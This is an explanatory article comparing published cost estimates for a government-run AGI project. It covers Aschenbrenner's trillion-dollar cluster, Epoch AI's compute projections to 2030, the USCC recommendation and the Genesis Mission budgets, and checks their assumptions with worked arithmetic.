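# Published cost estimates for a government-run AGI project and their assumptions

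## What the estimates try to price

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. A handful of private companies are trying to build it. Since 2024, writers, think tanks and official advisers have proposed that one or more governments fund such a project, much as the US government paid for the atomic bomb in the 1940s and the moon landings in the 1960s. Some have estimated the cost. The published figures range from about €31.5 billion over three years for a European laboratory to more than $1 trillion for one computing cluster, partly because the estimates cover different things.

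### What the money would buy

Most of the money would go on computing equipment, mainly accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A project needs a great many of them, connected by a network fast enough for them to train a single model together. Accelerators connected this way form a cluster. The cluster needs buildings, cooling, a grid connection or its own power plant, and electricity for as long as it runs. The project must also pay researchers and engineers, who are scarce and expensive.

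The basic unit in these estimates is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying 3.1 by 2.7. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform up to about 10¹⁵ FLOPs (a thousand trillion) per second. Newer chips are faster, so analysts commonly count chips in H100-equivalents. For example, 1,000 chips twice as fast as an H100 count as 2,000.

A training run is the single long computation that produces a model. If 100,000 H100s work for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed, a realistic rate, the run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Inference is running the finished model to get work out of it. A common rule of thumb is that a model uses two FLOP per parameter (the adjustable numbers that training sets) for every word fragment it reads or writes. A trillion-parameter model that writes a thousand fragments therefore uses about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or two seconds of an H100 at full speed. That is a trivial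 amount for one answer, but for a government that wants millions of copies running around the clock, inference could cost more than training.

Much of the confusion comes from counting costs in two different ways. Capital cost is the up-front price of chips, networking, buildings and power equipment. Amortized cost is the part of that price charged to one period or one training run. A $10 billion cluster with a useful life of five years has an amortized cost of $2 billion a year, so a three-month run on it accounts for $500 million.

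### The sum behind every estimate

Most of the estimates, whatever their wording, rest on the same identity:

total cost = (compute needed ÷ compute per dollar) + buildings + power + staff

As an example with invented round numbers, suppose a project needs 10²⁷ FLOP within 100 days. One accelerator as fast as an H100, running at 40 percent of its maximum speed, does about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, so the project needs roughly 290,000 of them. At $40,000 each, including networking, they cost $11.6 billion. With cooling, they draw about 400 megawatts, so buildings and power equipment at $10 million per megawatt add $4 billion. Electricity for the 100 days, at $60 per megawatt-hour, costs only about $60 million. Employing a thousand staff for a year at $1 million each costs $1 billion. The total is a little under $17 billion.

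The same run costs about $1.2 billion if the estimate counts only what the run uses up, with the cost of the chips spread over four years, the cost of the buildings spread over twenty, and staff paid for 100 days. Two papers could therefore use the same inputs and report totals that differ fourteenfold.

The first term, compute needed, affects the estimate most and is also the most uncertain. Nobody knows how much compute AGI needs, or whether compute alone would be enough. The term also has to include experiments and failed attempts, on which a laboratory spends heavily, so an estimate that counts only the final, successful training run will be too low. Compute per dollar is uncertain too, because it depends on what suppliers charge, how long the chips last and how heavily the operator uses them.

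### Three ways to reach a total

One method is to project the past growth of training compute or cluster size to some future year and price the hardware needed by then. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached his trillion-dollar cluster this way in 2024, and the research institute Epoch AI has extended the growth of training compute to 2030. This method gives the cost of continuing the trend, which is the cost of AGI only if AGI arrives at that point in the trend. That claim needs separate evidence.

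A top-down estimate starts from a budget, which is used to calculate what the project could buy. Epoch AI has done this too, for a US project funded at the Apollo programme's share of national output. Chessen and Martell (2025) take a looser approach in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*. They put the Manhattan and Apollo programmes at about 0.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) a year each and equate that to $100 billion today, though with US GDP now around $30 trillion it would be nearer $120 billion. The total is an input, based on what the country once spent on other programmes. It might not cover much, since they also mention that a single model could cost $100 billion to train by 2027, which is a full year's budget, and the programme they want would also pay for AI education, national data infrastructure, safety research and new energy production.

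The third method, a bottom-up estimate, adds up the prices of the things a project needs, such as accelerators, megawatts of power and staff salaries. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, costed its European "CERN for AI" in roughly this way. This kind of estimate is the easiest to check, because a reader can replace any line with a better price. However, it leaves out the cost of anything missing from the list, and even a correct total does not show whether the laboratory is big enough to succeed.

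In practice, authors mix the methods. They estimate the compute from a trend and the price of a data centre from a parts list. A comparison with Apollo then makes the total look affordable or absurd.

### A recommendation without a price

Demand for cost estimates grew sharply in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Congress created the USCC, a bipartisan body, in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved, listed the AGI program first among its ten key recommendations.

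The recommendation includes no cost figure, and no timetable or cluster size from which to estimate one. Under it, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, along with money to fund them. The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority in US defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. A DX rating would move a project up the queue for scarce chips and electrical transformers but would not by itself lower their price.

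Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies, as he said the Manhattan and Apollo projects had. He also said the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". That decision matters a good deal for any cost estimate, because a government that buys from Nvidia and rents from cloud companies pays their profit margins, while one that builds its own chips and data centres might pay less per unit, but later.

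The Commission's definition of AGI is also hard to price. It requires systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, and adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Matching a competent office worker may take a very different amount of compute from beating the best living mathematician. The Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper on China's open AI models, repeats the 2024 definition.

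Other proposals also gave no price. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, urges several parallel AGI "moonshots", with a large cluster on a military base near the capital and a national infrastructure bank to draw in private capital. It argues that several moonshots are possible "at an affordable cost" because AGI "is not a pure hardware game", but it gives no figure to support this. The argument also fits poorly with the identity above, in which hardware is the largest item, because each extra moonshot that trains its own frontier model would need much of that hardware again.

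No government appears to have published a plan for an AGI project with a cost estimate since then. The Commission moved on to other priorities, and The Tribune reported that the first item on its 2025 list was a new federal body for economic statecraft. The Commission's 2026 annual report, released on 18 November, covers the AI technology stack among other topics and is a good place to start looking for a newer official figure.

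### Why the Genesis Mission is not an AGI budget

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a publicly funded programme that has been compared to the Manhattan Project, by presidential order on 24 November 2025, under the leadership of the Department of Energy. The White House's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the department to connect federal supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models in one platform and to use it on problems such as fusion energy, biotechnology and new materials. The order does not mention AGI, so the programme's budget should not be read as the cost of a government-run AGI project. It also specifies no sum and makes the work subject to congressional appropriations.

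In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in commitments to the Genesis Mission from over 15 federal agencies (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The public components include over $200 million that the Department of Defense expected to commit in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, along with over $400 million from the National Science Foundation for 20 test beds and $100 million for datasets (FedScoop, *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*, 2026). The Energy Department chose 278 research projects under a $293 million call. The largest receives $60 million over three years to make nuclear plants quicker to build and cheaper to run (MeriTalk, *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*).

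Eleven companies added pledges worth $2.4 billion on 8 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, $100 million each from AMP and Emerald AI, and $50 million each from Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe and Micron. Very little of this is cash the government can spend freely. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes the pledges as AI tools and compute credits. Nvidia's pledge covers five years, and the company has not itemised it, according to *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* (Lilly, 2026). A credit's face value is also a poor guide to what it costs the supplier to provide.

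The headline sums are real, but they pay for the use of AI in science and engineering. The mission's director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop, in *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*, that people miss the point that it is "AI for something — for science, for engineering". The money goes to hundreds of teams, laboratories and datasets rather than to one central cluster. At the worked example's price of $40,000 per accelerator, the entire $60 million nuclear award would buy 1,500 chips. The whole $5 billion would buy 125,000, fewer than half of what that modest example needs, and would leave nothing for scientists. The order does list large-scale model training among the platform's uses, and a future AGI project could borrow the machines, but the science budget is still not an estimate of what AGI would cost.

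Genesis has no total of its own. Carl Coe, the Energy Department's chief of staff, said it was hard to define "exactly how much it is we need", according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*. The White House had asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, mainly to set up AI supercomputers. Both chambers rejected that request, and a Senate draft offered up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices, as FedScoop reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Gil calls the mission a decade-long endeavour. Its history is a reason for caution about announced totals in general, which can mix appropriations, requests and donated services spread over different years.

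### The estimates side by side

There is no official figure, so the estimates come from outside authors. The table gives the main totals in round numbers. Plans for a multinational project cannot be summarized in one line because they also raise the question of how members would divide the cost.

| Author | Date | Total | Period | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 2024 | More than $1 trillion | Up to about 2030 | One training cluster |
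| Epoch AI, trend to 2030 | 2024–25 | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Up to 2030 | Hardware for training runs that keep to the past growth rate |
| Chessen and Martell | 2025 | About $100 billion a year | Open-ended | An Apollo-style national programme, including education, energy and data |
| Epoch AI, Apollo's share of GDP | 2025 | More than $100 billion a year | A few years | The largest US training run that the budget allows |
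| Centre for Future Generations | 2024–25 | About €31.5 billion | First three years | A European public AI laboratory with its own computing |

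## The trillion-dollar cluster

The highest of these figures comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on where AI was heading, published in June 2024. The chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* projects the size of the largest training cluster from 2022 to 2030. The projected 2030 cluster has 100 million H100-equivalents, costs more than $1 trillion and draws 100 gigawatts, over 20 percent of US electricity production.

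### From GPT-4's cluster to 100 million chips

The projection starts from the cluster on which OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. By public estimates, it had about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. An H100 does two to three times the work of an A100, so the cluster was equivalent to 8,000 to 12,500 H100s. Aschenbrenner rounds this to 10,000.

He estimates its cost in two ways. Renting 25,000 A100s at $1 an hour each for two to three years comes to between $440 million and $660 million. Buying 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each costs $250 million, which he doubles because networking, the building, cooling, power and maintenance staff make up about half the cost of a cluster. Both methods give roughly $500 million, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. He prices the whole cluster because nobody can rent one of the world's largest for only the three months of a training run.

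From there the cluster grows by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) a year, making it ten times larger after two years and 10,000 times larger after eight. Aschenbrenner took this rate from the past growth of training compute and applied it to the number of chips. That works only if training runs stay about the same length, since a longer run gets more compute out of the same cluster.

The first four columns below are his. The last two estimate the costs he left vague, the first assuming a constant price of $50,000 per H100-equivalent and the second assuming that compute per dollar improves by 35 percent a year from 2024.

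| Year | H100-equivalents | Power | His cost | Cost at a constant price | Cost with 35% yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | 10 MW | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | Billions | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | Tens of billions | $50 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | Hundreds of billions | $500 billion | $150 billion |
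| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | More than $1 trillion | $5 trillion | $830 billion |

### How $5 trillion becomes $1 trillion

GPT-4's cluster cost $500 million, so one 10,000 times the size would cost $5 trillion if chips never got cheaper. For the cost to fall to $1 trillion, a dollar has to buy five times as much compute. Aschenbrenner says that "something like" a 35 percent yearly improvement would be enough, and at that rate a fivefold gain takes about five and a half years.

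His trillion-dollar figure requires the improvement to start around mid-2024. Eight years of improvement counted from August 2022 would give an elevenfold gain and a cluster costing only $450 billion. The later start is fair because the $25,000 he used for an H100 was a price from about the time he was writing.

The 35 percent rate looks optimistic next to the evidence in *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner notes that the compute per dollar of top AI chips rose less than tenfold over the previous decade, which is at most 26 percent a year, and he expected progress to slow if anything. At 26 percent a year for six years, the cluster would cost $1.26 trillion. He also estimated that Nvidia's next chip, the B100, offered about 1.5 times the compute per dollar of the H100. If a new generation arrived every two years and improved by the same factor, the cluster would cost about $1.5 trillion.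 If compute per dollar instead rose 50 percent a year, it would cost $440 billion. He thought suppliers' profit margins might shrink, but that shortages might push chip prices up and developers would have to pay for new power stations.

Prices since then have fallen more slowly than he assumed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts the capital cost of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at $31.2 billion for 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or about $31,000 each. Compared with Aschenbrenner's $50,000 in 2024, that is around 28 percent more compute per dollar each year. It puts Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $39.3 billion for 818,000 H100-equivalents, or $48,000 each, barely below the 2024 figure. These are outside estimates for two sites, and they leave out some running costs that Aschenbrenner's $50,000 includes. Still, they suggest that "more than $1 trillion"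 is a safer description of his 2030 cluster than "$1 trillion".

### Why 100 gigawatts is probably too high

Aschenbrenner assumes 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent in every row. An H100 draws 700 watts by itself, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 1,400 watts with cooling, networking and storage. His figure therefore includes some improvement on the H100, but none between 2024 and 2030. He thought energy efficiency could improve only a limited amount once designers had finished specialising chips for AI.

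If energy efficiency improved by 40 percent a year for six years, each watt would do about 7.5 times as much work, and 100 million H100-equivalents would need about 13 gigawatts instead of 100. Aschenbrenner argues that companies would still use 100 gigawatts and get more compute from it. But 7.5 times as many H100-equivalents would fit into a $1 trillion budget only if the price of each one fell as fast as efficiency rose.

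The estimate of 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent has been close so far. In late 2026, the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. It has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, and its computing equipment can draw 1,246 megawatts. That is 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or between 1.0 and 1.2 with cooling. If energy efficiency improved by 40 percent a year for four years from this point, the 2030 cluster would need roughly 26 gigawatts.

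The power needed per H100-equivalent may already be set to fall. In mid-2026 Epoch AI projected 3.7 million H100-equivalents at Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana by January 2028. Its November ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), lists the site at 1,632 megawatts of IT capacity. The two projections imply 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about half of Aschenbrenner's figure even after adding cooling. However, they date from different months, and Epoch often revises such projections. In October it cut the planned compute at another large site, in Cedar Rapids, by almost 40 percent.

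Aschenbrenner's cost and power estimates also don't match. A cluster that costs $1 trillion and draws 100 gigawatts costs $10 million per megawatt, chips included. Abilene costs roughly $30 million per megawatt on the same basis, and at that price a 100-gigawatt cluster would cost about $3 trillion. The estimates differ because Aschenbrenner assumes that the price of an H100-equivalent falls each year through 2030 while its power draw stays the same, which lowers his cost per megawatt. If the $1 trillion estimate is about right, the cluster would probably draw well below 100 gigawatts.

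Aschenbrenner estimated that 100 gigawatts of gas-fired power plants would cost about $100 billion, a tenth of the cluster's price, and that about 1,200 new gas wells could supply them. That looks like too few wells, because they would fuel only about 65 gigawatts at the output per well and electricity per cubic foot given in his notes. They would be enough for 13 or even 26 gigawatts.

### What he thought AGI would cost

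Aschenbrenner calls all of these "very rough numbers". He says the trillion-dollar cluster might have three times as much compute as his table lists, which would still be within his margin of error.

Aschenbrenner wrote in a parenthesis that he thought it "pretty likely" that AGI would need only a cluster of about $100 billion, or less. The trillion-dollar cluster was for training and running superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, or for AGI if that proved harder than he expected. Quoting $1 trillion as his estimate of the cost of AGI therefore overstates his view at least tenfold. On the 35 percent assumption, his trend reaches $100 billion in about 2027, which fits his prediction that AGI could arrive that year.

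The $100 billion estimate has much less support than the trillion-dollar one. He derives the trillion step by step from chips and prices, but the chapter doesn't calculate how much compute AGI requires. The $100 billion figure is an informed guess by someone who had worked at a leading laboratory.

The price of the cluster also excludes the factories that would make its chips. By his figures, one silicon wafer yields about 35 H100s, so 100 million H100s would require about 2.9 million wafers. That is nearly a full year's output from the two most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most AI chips. He expected TSMC to need dozens of new plants, at around $20 billion each, to supply both the cluster and all other buyers in 2030, and he thought the total, with memory and packaging, could exceed $1 trillion. Chip buyers would normally pay for those plants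 gradually through chip prices, but a government in a hurry might have to finance some of them directly.

### The cluster and the government project

In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure location. Congress would "appropriate trillions for chips and power", and the trillion-dollar cluster would be built "in record-speed". He doubts this will mean literal nationalisation. The government would more likely work with AI companies as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture with laboratories and cloud providers.

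The trillion dollars is therefore not a budget for the project. Aschenbrenner never says how much of it taxpayers would pay and how much the companies would. On his timetable, the companies would already have clusters worth around $100 billion when the project began, and the government might be able to use those without buying them. Building the 2030 cluster in 2028 would raise the cost, because the project would miss two years of falling prices. It would pay about $1.5 trillion for the same compute, even at his 35 percent.

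Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest in the outcome. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) describes his investment fund, Situational Awareness LP, whose backers include Stripe's founders, Patrick and John Collison. The trades Aschenbrenner has described in public include Nvidia, TSMC, memory makers, electricity companies and natural gas, all of which stand to gain if investors come to expect trillion-dollar clusters. The cluster chapter ends with a hint that Nvidia and TSMC shares were still far too cheap. Dubach points out that a financial analyst would normally have to disclose such interests, but the rules do not cover essays. These interests don't affect the arithmetic, which anyone can check, but they are a reason for more care with his judgment calls, especially his assumption that the growth will continue to 2030.

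### What companies have built since 2024

The cluster table's forecasts for 2024 and 2026 can now be checked, and both were close. Aschenbrenner expected the largest cluster of 2024 to have about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1, an earlier Musk data centre in Memphis, reached that number in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. For 2026 he expected about 1 million, with 1 gigawatt of power and a cost in the tens of billions of dollars. Colossus 2 is somewhat larger than that, Abilene almost matches it, and New Carlisle has fewer H100-equivalents but just over a gigawatt of IT capacity.

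The growth rate is also close to Aschenbrenner's 3.2-fold a year. Epoch finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. Only a few data centres have held the record, so the estimate is uncertain. When Epoch allowed for errors in its data, the rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1.

The comparison is slightly generous to him, because a data centre is not the same as a training cluster. The owner may divide a site among several models and customers, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of Colossus 2's chips have ever been used together in a single training run.

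In a second table, Aschenbrenner projected total annual world investment in AI. He expected it to roughly double each year, growing more slowly than the largest cluster.

| Year | Investment in the year | Accelerators shipped (H100-equivalents) | Share of US electricity production | Share of TSMC's advanced output in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
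| 2026 | $500 billion | Tens of millions | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | Many hundreds of millions | 100% | 400% |

The electricity column appears to count only the chips shipped in that year, at 1 kilowatt each. If so, the $8 trillion for 2030 buys about 485 million H100-equivalents at $16,500 each, well above the roughly $10,000 per chip in the trillion-dollar cluster. At the higher price, the cluster would cost $1.65 trillion.

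The capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft is a useful guide to world AI investment, for which nobody publishes an exact figure. The four companies spent $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025 (Quartz, 2026). They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, and had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, but if two-thirds of it is for AI, the four companies alone match Aschenbrenner's figures for both 2024 and 2026. Adding all the other companies and governments that invest in AI would bring the world total above his forecast.

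But higher spending does not always mean more computing power. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's planned spending to higher memory chip prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026).

Aschenbrenner also expected total AI investment to pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies will spend up to $1.16 trillion that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Google, Meta and Amazon cannot fund even their present spending from their own earnings. All three spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, and Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) describes plans to sell shares to raise $85 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent, and $95 billion for Meta. In Aschenbrenner's investment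 table, spending rises sixteenfold between 2026 and 2030.

### How others have scored the forecasts

Published reviews agree that Aschenbrenner's forecasts were more accurate on infrastructure than on politics. Dubach judged that by May 2026 most of Aschenbrenner's technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on course. Most of the political forecasts were not, since the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions and no coalition of democracies had formed. Dubach treats this judgment as provisional because some of the deadlines fall in 2027 and 2028.

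*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) reaches similar conclusions. It rates investment growth as ahead of forecast and leaves open the predictions of AGI by 2027 and the government project. It also finds that AI revenue was well behind his forecast as of June 2026, which matters because he expected revenue to pay for the clusters. Its author discloses that AI probably generated more than 30 percent of the text, so its grades deserve less weight than the measurements of data centres and spending.

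The 2028 row, with 10 million H100-equivalents and 10 gigawatts in one cluster, looks harder to meet. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by then, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, would have about 2.3 gigawatts of IT capacity, and Hyperion's projected 3.7 million H100-equivalents are little more than a third of the number Aschenbrenner expected. Companies could reach the 2028 figures by linking several sites for one training run. Aschenbrenner mentioned this and thought it would make the power much easier to find, but so far developers have done it only on a smaller scale. OpenAI's Stargate programme, which includes Abilene, is aiming for 10 gigawatts across all its sites. Quartz reported that by May 2026 it had plans for about seven gigawatts, with estimated investment of more than $400 billion.

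## Extending the growth of training compute to 2030

Aschenbrenner projected the number of chips in the largest cluster. Epoch AI projected the number of FLOPs in the largest training run, then worked out the hardware that run would need. Chip counts and training compute can grow at different rates, because developers can also get more compute by buying faster chips, running them for longer or using less precise arithmetic.

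Epoch AI published its projection in August 2024, when the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and multiplied by 4.1 for each of the six years to 2030. The result is roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 used. GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write only rudimentary text.

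The projection for 2030 depends heavily on the assumed growth rate, which compounds over six years. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would rise to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 with fourfold annual growth, 8 × 10²⁹ with fivefold and 2.3 × 10³⁰ with sixfold. The highest figure is 11 times the lowest, and at a given price per FLOP, the cost would differ by the same factor.

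### What could stop the growth

Most of Epoch AI's 2024 report examines whether a run of this size is physically possible. The ranges below are 80 percent confidence intervals.

| Limit | What Epoch expected by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
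| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion word fragments | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Delays in passing data through the model and between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch expected power to run short first. It estimated that US data centres had about 40 gigawatts of capacity and could reach 90 by 2030, with 60 going to uses other than AI. It assumed that the largest company would get a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and put 80 percent of that share, or 8 gigawatts, into one training run. A government that pooled the leading companies' data centres could in principle use far more of the 30, so power may limit a state project less than a private one.

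Epoch thought chipmakers could probably supply 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, if they kept expanding capacity at two bottlenecks, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins memory to processors.

Data was the most uncertain limit. Under a common rule for efficient training, a model should be trained on 20 tokens (word fragments) for each of its parameters, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens. Epoch put all the text on the indexed web at 500 trillion tokens and relied on images and video to supply the rest. Developers could also use AI models to write training data, but Epoch estimated, speculatively, that this might double the compute required.

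Latency matters only for much larger runs. A model has to process its training data in many batches, one after another, and adding chips cannot remove the delay in each step.

Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It did not try to determine whether anyone would pay for one.

### From 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to $200 billion

In a footnote, Epoch estimated that the hardware would cost around $200 billion, or half that if the training run lasted six months instead of three. The higher estimate assumed 30 million H100-equivalents operating at 40 percent of their top speed. Epoch expected developers to switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which stores numbers less precisely and lets an H100 do about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, twice its 16-bit speed. It also assumed that leading chips would get 44 percent faster and 10 percent more expensive each year,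 raising compute per dollar by about 31 percent.

The footnote gives no starting price, but the $30,000 per H100 that Epoch uses elsewhere in the report roughly reproduces the total. Thirty million H100s would have cost $900 billion in 2024, and six years of improvement would bring that down to about $180 billion. If $30,000 covers only the chip, the total leaves out much of the networking and all of the buildings. Aschenbrenner's $50,000, which covers the whole cluster, would give about $300 billion. At the more recent price of about $31,000 per H100-equivalent for OpenAI's Abilene site, four more years of improvement at Epoch's rate would put the 2030 cluster at about $320 billion.

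Epoch also estimated that building gas-fired power plants and running them during training would add about 40 percent to the cost of the chips by 2030. For $200 billion of chips, that is another $80 billion.

The $200 billion estimate and the report's best-known power figure, 6 gigawatts, describe different clusters. To get 6 gigawatts, Epoch assumed that training runs would lengthen to about seven months, three times as long as Llama's 72 days. That cluster would cost about $85 billion. A three-month run needs more chips at once, so its cluster would draw about 13 gigawatts and cost about $200 billion.

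### The 2025 update

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projected that training compute would keep growing four- to fivefold a year and that the largest run of 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP, half the earlier figure. It still put the price of the cluster at about $200 billion, although Epoch AI's summary of the report, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, says only that it would be over $100 billion. Both FLOP figures are rounded, so the halving may not mean much.

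*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates a cost of $200 billion by extending the growth of the largest clusters themselves to 2030. The projected cluster has two million chips, each costing $100,000 including other hardware, and draws 9 gigawatts. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expected a cluster of about 5 gigawatts with more than a million accelerators.

Epoch AI also expected that running a model over its lifetime would take about as much compute as training it, and a government would have to add that cost.

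According to the update, training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips because a frontier run used only 2.5 percent of the installed computing power. That total was growing 2.3-fold a year. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, a single run would need every AI chip in the world between about 2030 and 2032. The trend must therefore slow around when these forecasts end, unless chip production speeds up.

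### Why estimates for one run differ tenfold

In April 2025, online forum participants argued over a claim that companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on clusters that could train a "GPT-6-sized" model in 2028. One commenter thought that amount was far too low. Each GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-6 would need about 2 × 10²⁹, which is also Epoch's target.

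The commenter priced the training run using Rubin Ultra, a system that Nvidia had announced but not yet shipped. One rack would perform an estimated 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over four months at 40 percent of top speed. The run would therefore need 30,000 racks. At a guessed $12 million per rack, including the rest of the data centre, the total would be $360 billion.

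The person who made the original claim replied that he had counted generations differently, so he and the commenter had priced different amounts of computing. He defined a generation as a 500-fold increase in effective compute, which treats better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, and he put the cost of the training run at $6 billion. Two generations multiply effective compute by 250,000. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate IFP gives, they contribute a factor of about 240 over five years, and hardware has to contribute only the remaining factor of 1,000. The run then takes 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and at the commenter's prices the cluster costs $36 billion.

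The gap between the commenter's $360 billion and Epoch's $200 billion comes mostly from different assumptions about numerical precision. Using 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the commenter's figure, and shortening the run to three months would then raise it by a third, to about $240 billion.

| Estimate | FLOP | Arithmetic | Run length | Cost of cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 8-bit | 3 months | $200 billion |
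| Epoch AI, 2024, longer run | 2 × 10²⁹ | 8-bit | 6 months | $100 billion |
| Epoch's run, starting from Abilene's price | 2 × 10²⁹ | 8-bit | 3 months | $320 billion |
| Forum commenter | 2 × 10²⁹ | 16-bit | 4 months | $360 billion |
| Commenter's racks on Epoch's terms | 2 × 10²⁹ | 8-bit | 3 months | $240 billion |
| Original claim, reconstructed | 2 × 10²⁸ | 16-bit | 4 months | $36 billion |

Forecasts of chip prices add more uncertainty. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expected the total cost of owning an H100-equivalent to fall from $50,000 in 2023 to $20,000 in 2026 and $15,000 in 2027. Abilene's $31,000 per H100-equivalent is well above his 2026 figure, even though it leaves out some running costs.

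### The growth of training costs

Another method extrapolates the growth in training cost instead of compute. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the training costs of 41 frontier models. The amortized cost of hardware and energy for the final run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent range of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4 was the most expensive, at $40 million. Extending the trend from GPT-4 gives a cost of about $1 billion at the start of 2027, or $560 million to $2.3 billion across the range of growth rates.

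Buying GPT-4's hardware cost far more, about $800 million by their estimate and $500 million by Aschenbrenner's. Purchase costs had grown 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until the start of 2030, the hardware for the most expensive model would cost about $400 billion. The margin of error on the growth rate alone gives a range of about $120 billion to $1.4 trillion, so this method can do little more than confirm that Epoch's $200 billion is plausible.

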